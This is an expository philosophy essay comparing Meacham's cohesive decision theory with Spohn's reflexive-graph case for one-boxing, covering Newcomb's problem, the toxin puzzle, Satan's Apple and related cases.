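Always taking one box is far better. Now suppose she walks in and sees the million. She knows she will get $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the two boxes. Under evidential cohesive decision theory she should take one, because the best strategy assigns that act to her situation, so she gives up a certain $1,000. About one in a hundred followers of the theory sees an empty box instead. She must also leave the $1,000, so she gets nothing.

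A more flexible strategy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. A predictor facing this strategy can make either forecast come true, by filling the box or by leaving it empty. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves it empty, so the player gets only $1,000. But in the variant that MacDermott and his colleagues use, the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing the million. The flexible strategy is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. That is $10 more than always taking one box, so in this variant a cohesive theorist who finds the box empty takes the $1,000.

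Cohesive and standard decision theory agree in most everyday choices. The value of a strategy is usually a sum over the situations the agent might find herself in, where each term is her initial credence that she will be in that situation multiplied by the expected utility of the act the strategy assigns there. If her choice of strategy doesn't affect how likely the situations are, and what she does in one doesn't affect what she gets in another, she can find the best strategy by picking the best act for each situation separately. Standard decision theory recommends the same acts if she updates by conditioning and her utilities don't change.

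In the transparent game, the situations don't have fixed chances. The player has a 99% chance of finding herself in front of a million dollars conditional on always taking one box, but only a 1% chance conditional on always taking both.

Weatherson's coin game doesn't meet the other condition, because the EDT follower's willingness to say "Down" on tails removes her chance of winning 400 on heads. The evidential cohesive theorist therefore prefers always saying "Up" to the EDT follower's strategy, and she says "Up" even on tails, when she knows she can't win the 400. If that prize were below 60, she would prefer the EDT follower's strategy and say "Down" on tails. Her choice on tails depends on the size of a prize she knows she can't win, which many people will find strange.

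### Why rely on initial credences?

Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable given her current credences, whatever her initial ones were. His first response is that cohesive decision theory takes account of what she has learned. A decision problem includes her current credences, so when she learns something new, she faces a different problem, and the best strategy may assign a different act to it. Her initial credences only settle which strategy is best.

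He then asks what the critics mean by "reasonable". If they mean whatever maximises expected utility in the standard way, they have assumed that standard decision theory is right. If they mean whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, then its followers are doing what is reasonable given their current credences. The critics might instead ask why anyone should believe the theory. Meacham answers that it deserves belief to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct, and that it arguably does better than standard decision theory in several cases.

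The argument about "reasonable" shows that cohesive decision theory is consistent, but Meacham criticised the two-boxers' stock reply for showing little more than that CDT is consistent. The critics can also make their complaint without the word "reasonable". The player can see the million, she cares only about money, and she knows she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. She uses this knowledge to find the right entry in her strategy, but it played no part in the ranking that selected the strategy. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has an intuition about a case, and Meacham has said that a decision rule should be judged against such intuitions. He accepts that this one counts against him.

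### What initial credences are

The rule's advice also depends on the meaning of "initial credences", and Meacham discusses three readings. One is that they are the first credences the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable because it is arbitrary to treat her first credences as mattering more than her last ones.

He thinks it is more attractive to use her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians hold that these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a related reading that uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Cohesive decision theory would then resemble an "ideal observer" theory, in which an ideal subject sets the standard for what is prudent. In the 2009 draft, Meacham listed all three readings without choosing among them.

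Using ur-priors instead of first credences is less arbitrary, but it makes the rule more demanding. Suppose an evidential theorist is born knowing that the opaque box is empty. If her first credences count, her best strategy is to take both boxes, because she has never expected to get anything by taking one. Her ur-priors leave out everything she knows, including that the box is empty. According to them, always taking one box still has an expected value of $990,000, so she should take only the opaque box, even though she has always known it is empty.

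They also complicate the worked example, which compared strategies for a single game. A comprehensive strategy covers every decision problem, including Schwarz's game in which a demon rewards those who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose this demon is also right 99% of the time, and that the player initially thinks she is equally likely to meet him or the usual predictor. Everyone should take both boxes in the demon's game. Someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem then averages $501,000 over the two games, slightly more than the $500,500 for someone who one-boxes in it.

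The player's wider evidence can change this result. A strategy can assign different acts to people who have learned different things about the world, so evidence that vengeful demons are rare can favour one-boxing. But noticing that she is facing the usual predictor today isn't enough, since the demon would reward her for what she does in exactly this situation. Cohesive decision theory's recommendation therefore depends on how likely each kind of predictor is given the rest of her evidence.

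### Changed values, forgotten credences and other people

The first formula has another awkward feature, because it uses the agent's initial utilities. Someone who once cared about everyone's happiness and now cares only about money would have to keep promoting happiness, since the best strategy by her initial utilities assigns her those acts. She may also have forgotten what her initial credences were. Meacham gives a second version that depends only on her current credences, her current utilities and the acts available:

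CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

The inner sum evaluates a strategy using one candidate for her initial credences, icᵢ, together with her current utilities. The outer sum averages the results, weighting each candidate by her current credence that it was hers. Suppose a strategy is worth 100 by one candidate, in which she is 70% confident, and 50 by another, in which she is 30% confident. Its overall value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. Under this version, the woman who now cares only about money may pursue it.

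The second version also matters to the argument, because Elga's example led Meacham to restrict the Binding Principle to rules that use only these current inputs. Of the two formulas, only the second defines such a rule, so Meacham can say that even a rule of the same general form as CDT and EDT can avoid leading Eve to disaster. His definition of a self-recommending rule has the same restriction, so he is cautious when he claims that cohesive theories recommend themselves as they should.

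Cohesive decision theory coordinates what one person does at different times. In the published paper Meacham adds a global version that coordinates different people. A *global comprehensive strategy* (GCS) pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

where each oupᵢ is a candidate for the one correct, objective ur-prior. Each agent should perform the act that the best global strategy picks out for her. Meacham uses an objective ur-prior so that he doesn't have to decide whose priors to use.

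This rule could help the infinitely many advisors in their cubicles, who all care only about Eve. A global strategy on which the first million accept their pieces and the rest refuse would keep her in the Garden with almost the whole apple. But the formula uses the utilities of whoever is applying it, so it is less helpful to people whose interests conflict. Suppose two selfish people would both gain by cooperating, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other cooperates. Each most prefers a global strategy on which she cheats and the other doesn't, so if both follow the rule, they both cheat.

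### The drinker, the apple and the desert

Meacham admits that his rules also have counterintuitive consequences. The evidential versions recommend leaving the $1,000 in the transparent game. Another counterintuitive consequence concerns the alcoholic who expects to drink if she goes to the bar. Suppose she values an evening at home at 5, an evening at the bar without drinking at 10, and an evening at the bar with drinking at −50. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that she would drink, then under standard decision theory the expected value of going to the bar is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44, so she should stay at home.

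The best strategy, however, is to go to the bar and not drink. Cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by how well things would go if she stuck to them, regardless of how likely she is to do so. So according to the theory, she should go to the bar, even though she will probably drink there. Going would have been right if she could have bound herself to stay sober, but she couldn't.

This resembles Meacham's own objection to the Binding Principle, which was that its defenders excuse a bad result in one case by pointing to a different case where the agent has extra options. Under his own rule, the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act in that different case. He isn't inconsistent, because he judges the rule by its results in the original case and counts the drinker's evening as a point against it. But a defender of standard decision theory may reasonably wonder why someone who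 can't bind herself should act as if she had.

No strategy is best in Satan's Apple, so Meacham again permits any that comes close enough to the limit. If "close enough" means within a millionth, Eve may stop after the first 20 pieces, but she may also stop after 21, or after a thousand. When Satan offers piece 21, one permitted strategy has her refuse it and another has her take it, so she may do either. The same is true of every later piece, so Eve could take every piece and lose the Garden without making any choice that his rule forbids. As Meacham notes, cohesive decision theory only *permits* Eve to stop, whereas the rules of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require it if she has already planned or committed herself to stopping.

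This is still an improvement on standard decision theory, which *requires* her to take each piece when her choices don't influence one another. Meacham's rule doesn't force her into disaster, which is all he needs for the argument from "ought implies can", but it doesn't ensure that she stays in the Garden.

The man who dithers in the desert is in a similar position. The causal version ranks his strategies by his initial credences about where Death is waiting, which stay the same as he walks. If Damascus looked safer at the start, he should walk straight there. If the two cities are exactly tied, one best strategy takes him to Damascus and another to Aleppo, so the rule allows him to turn round as often as he likes but no longer forces him to.

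### Do these rules answer "Why ain'cha rich?"

Meacham concludes that his rules escape the argument from riches. This seems right for the evidential version, at least in the cases people have used in that argument. Agents who follow it one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and usually get the million. In Arntzenius's baseball case, they always back the Yankees, because that is the best strategy from the initial standpoint.

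The evidential version may only have moved EDT's main fault to an earlier standpoint. Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers try to get good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) defend this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, using a case without a predictor.

A gang has abducted John and secretly tossed a fair coin. On heads they will free him, and on tails they will torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is either red or green. The chance of red is 90% on tails and 10% on heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round, and his captors then erase his memory. John is sure that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

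He now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, this makes it 90% likely that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it, so the news is less bad. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that under EDT he should therefore pay, although the payment can't affect the coin. They acknowledge that their calculation depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason after memory loss. An evidential cohesive theorist wouldn't pay. Before he sees any light, his chance of torture is 50% whether or not his strategy is to pay, so paying would only lose him a dollar or two.

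The causal version has more trouble with the argument from riches. Suppose that at twenty a player could have bound herself to one-boxing, in a way that the predictor would notice when he studies her at thirty. CDT would have recommended binding herself, so "do what you would have bound yourself to do" suggests taking one box. But in Meacham's formula one supposes only that she *will act* in accordance with a strategy, not that she has bound herself to it, and she chooses between one and two boxes after the prediction. If imaging on this supposition leaves the prediction as it was, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. To get one-boxing, one has to treat the strategy as already in place when the predictor studies her, for example as a lasting disposition that he can detect.

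Isaacs and Levinstein describe cohesive decision theory as keeping to the commitments you would have chosen for yourself when your life began, at a time when nobody had yet predicted anything about you. They say it recommends one-boxing because of a hypothetical earlier plan, not because one-boxing is good news. This makes sense if the plan could have influenced the prediction. But in the case Meacham used against causal theorists who can bind themselves, the predictor made his forecast before the player was born, so none of her commitments or dispositions could have influenced it.

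Let *p* be her initial credence that the million is in the box. Imaging leaves *p* the same for both strategies, so on the causal version one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Using ur-priors removes her evidence about when the predictor acted, but it doesn't change this result. Imaging works on each possibility separately, and in every possibility where he acted before her birth, her strategy has no effect on what he did. She takes both boxes, whether or not she can see inside them, and usually leaves with $1,000.

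She can also see in advance that people who take one box usually end up rich, which Meacham says is what gives the argument from riches its force. So the evidential version of his theory escapes the argument, as he claims, but the causal version does not. The evidential version still recommends one-boxing when the prediction was made before her birth. But it ranks the earlier plan best only because following that plan is evidence that she will get a million dollars, so Isaacs and Levinstein's description no longer fits.

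A causal theorist who wants to one-box here needs to find something that influences both the prediction and the choice. In the Oxford master's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett accepts CDT's principle that only causal dependence matters, but thinks CDT goes wrong when somebody has predicted or simulated the agent. Barnett's alternative, policy-based causal decision theory, evaluates whole policies and does not condition on some of the agent's observations. Barnett therefore has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. A policy can be one of the prediction's causes if it exists before the prediction, but not if it comes into existence only when the agent chooses.

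## Spohn's case that causal decision theorists should take one box

Spohn thinks that the player's own decision can influence both the prediction and the choice. A decision is a state of mind that can come well before the act it leads to, though people usually treat deciding to take one box and taking it as a single event. If the decision comes early enough, the predictor may be responding to the decision itself, and then deciding on one box helps to put the million there. A causal theorist could recommend that decision for its effects, as she would recommend anything else.

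Besides the taunt about riches, a repeated version of the game made Spohn doubt two-boxing, as he explains in *Dependency Equilibria*, a 2003 paper with an earlier form of the argument. Suppose a follower of CDT plays once a day for a hundred days. On the last day she takes both boxes, and a predictor who understands her leaves the opaque one empty. Nothing she does on day 99 can change that, so she takes both boxes then too, and the same reasoning works back to the first day. She ends up with $100,000, when she might have had $100 million. Some philosophers distrust reasoning backwards from the last round, but Spohn found it forceful, so he looked for the mistake in the single game.

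### Separating the decision from the act

The argument uses causal graphs. Each node stands for a variable, such as how many boxes the player takes, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly influences the second.

The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has three nodes, for the act, the prediction and the money. Arrows run from the act to the money and from the prediction to the money, but none connects the act and the prediction. The player therefore can't affect the prediction, so she should take both boxes. The predictor's excellent record doesn't appear in the graph. Causal theorists don't deny the record, but they think it shouldn't be used to calculate what an act is worth.

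Spohn's graph adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. If this were the right graph, everyone would agree that the player should take one box. But the new arrow seems to run backwards in time, and Spohn thinks backward causation would be absurd here. He defends the graph as an abbreviation of a larger one in which every arrow runs forwards.

The larger graph needs *decision nodes* as well as *action nodes*. An action node stands for what the agent does, and a decision node stands for the state of mind that causes her to do it, including all the beliefs and desires that lead to the decision. Many decision theorists use "decision node" for the act, and Spohn complains that this blurs the distinction from the start. He calls a graph with both kinds of node a *reflexive decision graph*, because the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own actions.

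A decision that has its own node can have effects that don't pass through the act. Spohn says that his entire argument depends on this possibility. It is a familiar one, since people's intentions show in their faces and gestures before they act, and he remarks that there is something eerie about people who reveal their inner life only through their actions. Spohn leads a research project at the University of Konstanz, *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, whose page uses the term "sensitive rationality" for taking such side effects into account.

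### Deciding to drink the toxin

Spohn thinks his argument is most convincing for the toxin puzzle, where the prize explicitly depends on a state of mind. He compares two graphs. In one, you decide only when you are standing in front of the toxin. Your decision influences whether you drink, which influences how you feel. The scan took place the night before and influences only the payment. Nothing connects your decision to the scan, so you should decide not to drink.

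This graph describes someone who didn't have the intention by midnight, as the offer required. In the second graph, the decision comes before midnight, with arrows to both the result of the scan and what you do the next day. If you decide to drink, the scanner detects this and you get the money and the illness, whereas you get neither if you decide not to drink. The money is worth far more to you than a few hours of feeling well, so deciding to drink is better because of what it causes. The next day you empty the glass, or at least try to. You may be unable to swallow, but Spohn thinks that even someone who foresaw this should not deny that you had the intention.

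Kavka would object that the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and that you know this in advance. Spohn's answer depends on a demanding view of what it is to have decided. On this view, deciding to drink also requires intending to stick to your decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. If you even think you might reconsider tomorrow, you haven't decided tonight, and the scanner will correctly show that you haven't.

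So from your own point of view there can be only one decision about drinking, though an observer may see two. Spohn gives the example of a woman who firmly and honestly intends to marry her fiancé, and two weeks later just as firmly doesn't. Her first decision was real even though she later made another, but she couldn't have made it while expecting to make the second.

You also have some choice about when to decide. Spohn argues that you should decide tonight rather than tomorrow, because deciding tonight is worth more to you. People often decide early, as when they choose a holiday months ahead or go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning.

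This is a good reply to the claim that a rational person could never end up drinking, but it does less to show how you could form the intention. Spohn treats intending to drink as being in a state of mind in which drinking is the best thing to do, and he counts the payment in favour of drinking because the same decision leads to both. Kavka doesn't count the payment as a reason to drink, because it doesn't depend on the drinking. If he is right that intentions rest on reasons for acting, you can't form the intention merely by noticing that it would earn you the money. Spohn admits that drinking the toxin takes some courage. He places the case between Newcomb's problem, where he thinks a player needs no willpower to stick to her decision, and that of Ulysses, who would have needed superhuman willpower to do without the ropes.

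### What the prediction depends on

Ellery Eells had already put the decision into the graph of Newcomb's problem in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. As Spohn reports it, Eells wanted to explain why the predictions match the acts so well. Neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, so by a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, they must have a common cause. Eells didn't need to say what it was. In his graph, an unknown factor has one arrow to the prediction and another to the player's decision, and the decision has an arrow to the act.

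Eells concludes that the player should take both boxes, even if she follows EDT. Ordinarily, her act would be evidence about the unknown factor, and therefore about the prediction. But the factor influences her act only through her decision, so if she knows her own state of mind, she already has all the evidence about the factor that the act could give her. In statistical terms, the decision *screens off* the act from the prediction.

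Suppose that knowing her own beliefs and desires leaves the player 30% confident that the million is there. She should be 30% confident of this whether she supposes that she takes one box or both. One-boxing is then worth $300,000 to her and two-boxing $301,000. CDT finds the same $1,000 difference, although she has calculated it by conditioning.

Spohn agrees with Eells about this graph, but he thinks the decision itself is a simpler candidate for the common cause, since it may influence both the prediction and the act. If the predictor reads the agent's decision correctly 99% of the time, deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 and deciding to take two is worth $11,000. The values would be the same if she had bound herself before the prediction.

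Spohn suggests that a player can find reason to think the predictor responds to her decision, and not to some unknown factor behind it, by asking how he manages to be right so often. It is too improbable that he has been lucky every time, and his success would still be luck if he went by the shape of people's noses. The player already has a theory about herself, that she does what is rational, and she can't believe that anyone has a better one. It is natural for her to suppose that the predictor uses the same theory. In that case, he probably learned it by observing the effects of her rationality rather than by studying what made her rational.

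In that earlier paper Spohn claimed only that a player *may* see her situation in this way. He couldn't say that she should, because the story doesn't explain how the predictor works. Eells's graph might be the right one, or the predictor might expect her to give in to the temptation of the extra thousand. The title of the 2012 paper is bolder, saying that causal decision theorists *should* take one box.

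The earlier caution seems right, because a predictor could predict well without responding to anyone's decision. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a predictor who examines the players and may also know things like their age, their grades and where they were born. None of these is an effect of a decision about boxes. If the predictor relied on them, Eells's graph would fit, and Spohn would have to agree that the player should take both boxes.

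Eells's argument also raises a difficulty for Spohn's own graph, because the decision screens off the act from the prediction there too. Once the player knows that she has decided on one box, taking it gives her no further evidence of the million and does nothing to bring it about. Given her decision, the best *act* is therefore to take two boxes on either graph. The graphs give different answers only about which *decision* is best, since a decision influences the prediction in Spohn's graph and not in Eells's. Spohn's case relies on evaluating the decision. Informally, he takes it to be obvious that someone who rationally decides on one box will then just take it. His formal theory has a rule for removing the decision node that leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction.

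### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that he hasn't simply adopted EDT. In all three, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but the reason differs from story to story.

| What causes the cancer | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Don't smoke |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | Smoke, if you want to |
| The desire to smoke, by some route other than smoking | Don't have the desire, and so don't smoke |

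The second story has the structure of Eells's graph. Someone with the desire probably has the gene, but not smoking won't remove the gene, so she would be giving up a pleasure for nothing. Spohn adds that nobody can redraw this story so that the decision comes first, because a smoker has her genes before she makes any decision. By contrast, the player in Newcomb's problem may be able to see her decision as coming before the prediction.

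The third story has the same structure as Spohn's own graph, with the desire in place of the decision. It is less convincing as advice. A woman who already has the desire is already at risk, and refusing a cigarette won't make her any safer. Under ordinary CDT, she should smoke. Spohn says that a rational person wouldn't have the desire, which may be true, but people can't usually drop a desire just because they learn it is bad for them. Decisions are more under our control than desires are, so his treatment of Newcomb's problem is more plausible than this story, but advice about which state of mind to be in is still of little use to someone already in the wrong one.

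### Deciding before you have heard of the boxes

Spohn himself raises the obvious objection, which is about timing. In the toxin puzzle you hear about the offer early enough to decide in advance, but in Newcomb's problem the player seems to decide when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has made the prediction.

Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. The player may start deliberating only then, because nobody told her about the game before, but it doesn't follow that she decides only then. Perhaps she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Spohn compares this with beliefs. You have probably never asked yourself whether there are polar bears in Africa, but your mind has long been made up. The predictor could detect the player's commitment by observing how consistently rational she is. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange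 to be committed on a question one has never considered. He says this may be a weakness in his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one and that it doesn't arise in the toxin puzzle.

Neal rejects the reply because people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion. In Neal's version of the game, the player has pencil and paper and plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal considers this time essential because earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

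Spohn accepts that a player with the best of intentions may reopen the question in front of the boxes, or decide that she can outsmart the predictor. His claim is that, from her own point of view, she should see the question as settled. But this only helps a player who can honestly see it that way, and someone who is still weighing the arguments can't.

It is unclear whether the reply covers a person who has never thought about the problem. She may always have been disposed to reach a certain conclusion if anyone asked, which is a standing attitude in one sense, and a good predictor could detect it. But it isn't a decision in the demanding sense that Spohn needed for the toxin puzzle, because she can't have refused to reconsider a question that never occurred to her.

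The comparison with polar bears is also too simple. People can answer that question in a moment, but they think about Newcomb's problem for years and change their minds, as Spohn did. If he had met the predictor in 1985 and his deliberation had uncovered a standing commitment, it would have been a commitment to take both boxes.

Suppose a lifelong two-boxer first reads Spohn's paper in front of the boxes and is persuaded. Her new decision comes after the prediction, so it can't have influenced the prediction. Spohn could say that she was always open to his argument and that the predictor noticed this. But then her openness influenced both the prediction and her decision. That is Eells's graph, with her openness as the unknown factor, and Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes in that case. His reply therefore works for a player whose deliberation only reveals what she had already settled,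 but not for one who makes up her mind in front of the boxes.

### Is it still causal decision theory?

CDT is usually defined as evaluating an option by what causally depends on it (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*), and Spohn claims to meet this standard. Every arrow in his reflexive graphs is an ordinary causal arrow. He gives weight to the correlation between act and prediction only in the special case where the agent's own decision produces it, and he still advises the person with the smoking gene to smoke. He also argues that two-boxing can't be what defines CDT, because Eells's theory recommends two-boxing too, and philosophers classify it as a version of EDT.

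These are good reasons to say that he hasn't adopted EDT. It is less clear that he has kept CDT as most of its defenders understand it. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) gives a common definition in terms of graphs. To evaluate an act, a follower of CDT treats it as if someone had set it from outside, which means deleting all the arrows that lead into it. In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, this deletes the arrow from the decision to the act. The act then has no connection with the prediction, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Spohn gets his result by evaluating the decision rather than the act.

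Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's account of the dispute between CDT and EDT makes this look like a smaller change. According to *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, they suggest that both sides should calculate with conditional probabilities, and that the two sides disagree only about whether an act counts as an intervention from outside. Spohn says his own 1976 account was very close to theirs, and he could be read as keeping the intervention but moving it from the act to the decision.

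A more traditional causal theorist can accept much of this. Burgess, for example, already favours committing to one box in time, so he can agree that an early decision to take one box is best if it influences the prediction. But he thinks that a player in front of the boxes should take both, whatever she decided before. Spohn thinks that a player who really has decided has no further choice to make at that point and only has to carry out her decision.

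## How Spohn derives the result, and what it implies for cooperation

Spohn's informal argument compares two decisions, but a player in front of the boxes compares two acts. His formal theory moves from the first comparison to the second by removing the decision from the graph, which leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Most of the mathematics is standard, but the direction of that arrow depends on a rule Spohn introduces.

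### Deleting a variable and cutting arrows

The *causal Markov condition* connects a causal graph with probabilities. It holds if, once you know the values of a variable's parents (its direct causes), you can learn nothing more about that variable from any others except its effects. For example, air pressure influences both a barometer and the weather. A falling barometer is therefore evidence of a coming storm, but it gives you no further information about the storm if you already know the air pressure.

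Spohn adds that a variable's parents must be the smallest set of earlier variables for which this holds. Given the time order, the probabilities determine the whole graph, and he defines direct causal dependence in this way. These probabilities are the agent's own credences, so the graph shows what she believes about causes.

Every graph leaves things out, so Spohn works out how a graph should change when we delete a variable. Arrows that don't involve the variable stay. If it was a link in a chain, a new arrow joins the variable before it to the variable after it. If it was a common cause, a new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one. Deleting the air pressure therefore adds an arrow from the barometer to the storm, because the barometer falls first and is still a sign of the storm.

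A rarer kind of new arrow appears if a child sometimes knocks the barometer. When you know that the reading has fallen, learning that the child knocked the barometer gives you less reason to expect a storm, so the graph also needs an arrow from the knock to the storm once the air pressure is deleted. Spohn proves that these new arrows are the right ones, as long as no two variables are independent through mere numerical coincidence. An arrow in a reduced graph can therefore mean that one variable influences another, but it can also result from deleting a common cause.

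The other operation is *truncation*, which Spohn and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both use. Suppose you turn the barometer's needle by hand. Its position now depends on you and no longer on the air pressure, so truncation cuts every arrow that leads into it. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents. Truncation drops the factors for your acts and keeps the rest.

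The order of the two operations matters. If you first truncate the graph by cutting the arrow into the barometer, and then delete the air pressure, nothing connects the barometer with the storm. If you delete the air pressure first, you get an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Truncation doesn't remove that arrow, because it cuts only arrows that lead *into* the barometer, so you would conclude that you could bring on a storm by turning the needle.

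### No probabilities for one's own acts

Spohn bases his version of CDT on two principles. According to "no probabilities for acts", a model of someone's choice should contain no credences about which available act she will perform. She forms an intention from her desires and her other beliefs. She may well then believe that she will carry it out, but that belief comes too late to help her form the intention.

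According to "acts are exogenous", the agent's acts have no causes within the model. Spohn derives this from the other principle. An arrow into an act would require a probability for the act given its cause, and the model contains no such probabilities. Spohn has also said, less technically, that as soon as you think about what might cause your possible actions, you have switched from the perspective of someone choosing to that of an observer.

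The principles and the Markov condition together imply that an act is probabilistically independent of whatever it doesn't influence. Spohn regards this as characteristic of CDT. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, this independence leads directly to taking both boxes.

Spohn then questions his own principles. People make their acts depend on circumstances, but they can do so only in some ways. When he has lost his glasses, the best plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. He can only make his acts depend on something he knows when he acts, and he always knows his own state of mind. So a workable plan makes each act depend on a decision node.

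People also predict their own actions. Spohn knows, for example, that he will drive on the right tomorrow. He explains other people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see why he shouldn't explain his own in the same way. Such predictions and explanations also require a graph with decision nodes.

### The reflexive model

Each action node in a reflexive decision graph has exactly one parent, a decision node. Each decision node influences at least one action node, and a single decision may settle a series of acts. A *reflexive decision model* adds utilities and a probability for every variable, including the agent's acts and decisions. It must also meet two conditions that Spohn labels SK and TR.

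SK (self-knowledge) is a condition Spohn takes from Eells. It requires that, at the time of the first decision in the model, the agent is certain which decision situation she is in, meaning which beliefs and desires she has and what they lead her to decide.

SK creates a puzzle because the whole model represents the agent's present situation, which is also one of the values of a decision node inside the model, and the model can't contain itself. Spohn's solution is TR, for "truncated reduction". The node contains a smaller, ordinary decision model, obtained by deleting the first decision node from the full model and then cutting all arrows into the acts which that decision settles. The full model adds only the agent's certainty that she is in this situation, and whatever follows from that certainty.

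When the agent evaluates her acts, she leaves out her certainty about what she will do. Spohn can therefore let her have beliefs about what she will do and still apply the principle of "no probabilities for acts" to the choice she is making now.

### The arrow that runs backwards

In Spohn's full graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision influences both the prediction and the act, which together determine the money. Suppose the player gives each decision a probability of 50%, leaving aside what she knows about her own decision. She always does what she decides, and the predictor reads her decision correctly 99% of the time.

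If we now delete the decision from the graph, we have to connect the prediction and the act with an arrow, because the decision was their common cause. By the ordinary rule, the arrow runs from the earlier to the later, here from the prediction to the act. Truncation then cuts the arrow because it leads into an act. This leaves the usual graph, on which the player should take both boxes.

To avoid this, Spohn changes the rule for the agent's present decision. When one deletes that decision, every new arrow between an act it settles and another of its effects must start at the act, even if the other effect came earlier. The arrow now runs from the act to the prediction, so truncation doesn't remove it.

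| | Arrow follows time | Spohn's rule |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the decision | Prediction → act | Act → prediction |
| After truncation | No arrow | Act → prediction |
| Chance of the million if she takes one box | 50% | 99% |
| Chance of the million if she takes both | 50% | 1% |
| Expected value of one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Expected value of both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Before truncation, the two reduced graphs have the same probabilities. In both, for example, there is a 49.5% chance that she takes one box and the predictor expected it. This equals the chance of the prediction times the chance of the act given the prediction, and also the chance of the act times the chance of the prediction given the act, since both products are 0.5 × 0.99. Truncation discards the factor for the act, and the direction of the arrow determines which factor that is. If the arrow follows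 time and runs from prediction to act, she is left with the 50% chance of the prediction, whereas under Spohn's rule it runs from act to prediction and she is left with the chance of the prediction given what she does.

These are the figures that CDT and EDT gave for the same player at the outset, but the new rule is narrower than EDT. Eells's graph, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, shows the difference. Deleting the decision from that graph leaves an arrow from the unknown factor to the act, and truncation cuts that arrow. No path then leads from the act to the prediction, so the player should take both boxes. An evidential theorist who didn't know her own state of mind would still count her act as evidence about the prediction.

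### Does the rule assume its conclusion?

Spohn denies that his arrow represents backward causation. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, observe that if declining the thousand did cause the predictor to have supplied the million, CDT would agree with EDT about taking one box. Spohn's argument doesn't require such causation. When the new arrow connects an act to another effect of the same decision, it can only reflect their common cause, the deleted decision.

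Spohn also argues for the direction of the new arrows. If they followed time, truncation would cut those from earlier side effects of the decision and keep those to later ones. But whether a side effect comes before or after the act makes no difference to the causal structure, so he thinks it shouldn't affect the advice.

Suppose a scanner records the player's decision and a computer works out the prediction from the recording. The computer may finish a minute before she acts or a minute after. Either way, her decision influences both the prediction and the act, and the act doesn't influence the prediction. If the arrows followed time, she should take both boxes when the computer finishes before she acts and one box when it finishes after. That would be absurd, so Spohn is right to want the two cases treated alike.

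However, a causal theorist can also treat the two cases alike by ignoring the connection in both. If she truncates first, cutting the arrow from the decision to the act, then deleting the decision no longer links the act to the prediction, and she takes both boxes however fast the computer is. Spohn would object that this throws away the information that the act and the prediction have a common cause. It does, but everybody does the same with the barometer. Someone who turns the needle *should* ignore the fact that air pressure usually affects both the needle and the weather.

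So Spohn needs a reason to treat a decision differently from air pressure, and he has a fairly good one. When you turn the barometer's needle by hand, you replace the air pressure as the cause of its position. You can't replace your own decision as the cause of your act in the same way, because deciding is how you control your acts. If your decision has side effects, you bring them about along with the act.

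The formal rule restates the informal argument, though, and adds no independent support for it. Spohn says he found the right choice intuitively clear in the reflexive graphs, and his rule carries that verdict over to the smaller graph. A causal theorist who thinks the player should evaluate her act on its own therefore has no new reason to change her mind. But the construction shows that one can recommend one-boxing without giving up either of Spohn's principles, which many causal theorists would have doubted.

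### The missing decision rule

A complete theory would also need a rule that picks out the rational acts for every decision situation in a reflexive model. Spohn asks what this rule is and answers, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

Spohn expects the reasoning to work backwards. At the last decision node, the agent has no further decisions to consider, so she can maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. At the node before it, she can take as given what she will rationally do at the last one, and so on back to the present. Economists call this *sophisticated choice*. But in a reflexive model, one decision can also settle several later acts at once. This adds an element of *resolute choice*, in which a person adopts a plan and carries it out even where she would otherwise have chosen differently. Spohn hopes to combine the two but doesn't say how. The problem is harder because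 an agent may expect her beliefs and values to change in many ways, for instance by forgetting.

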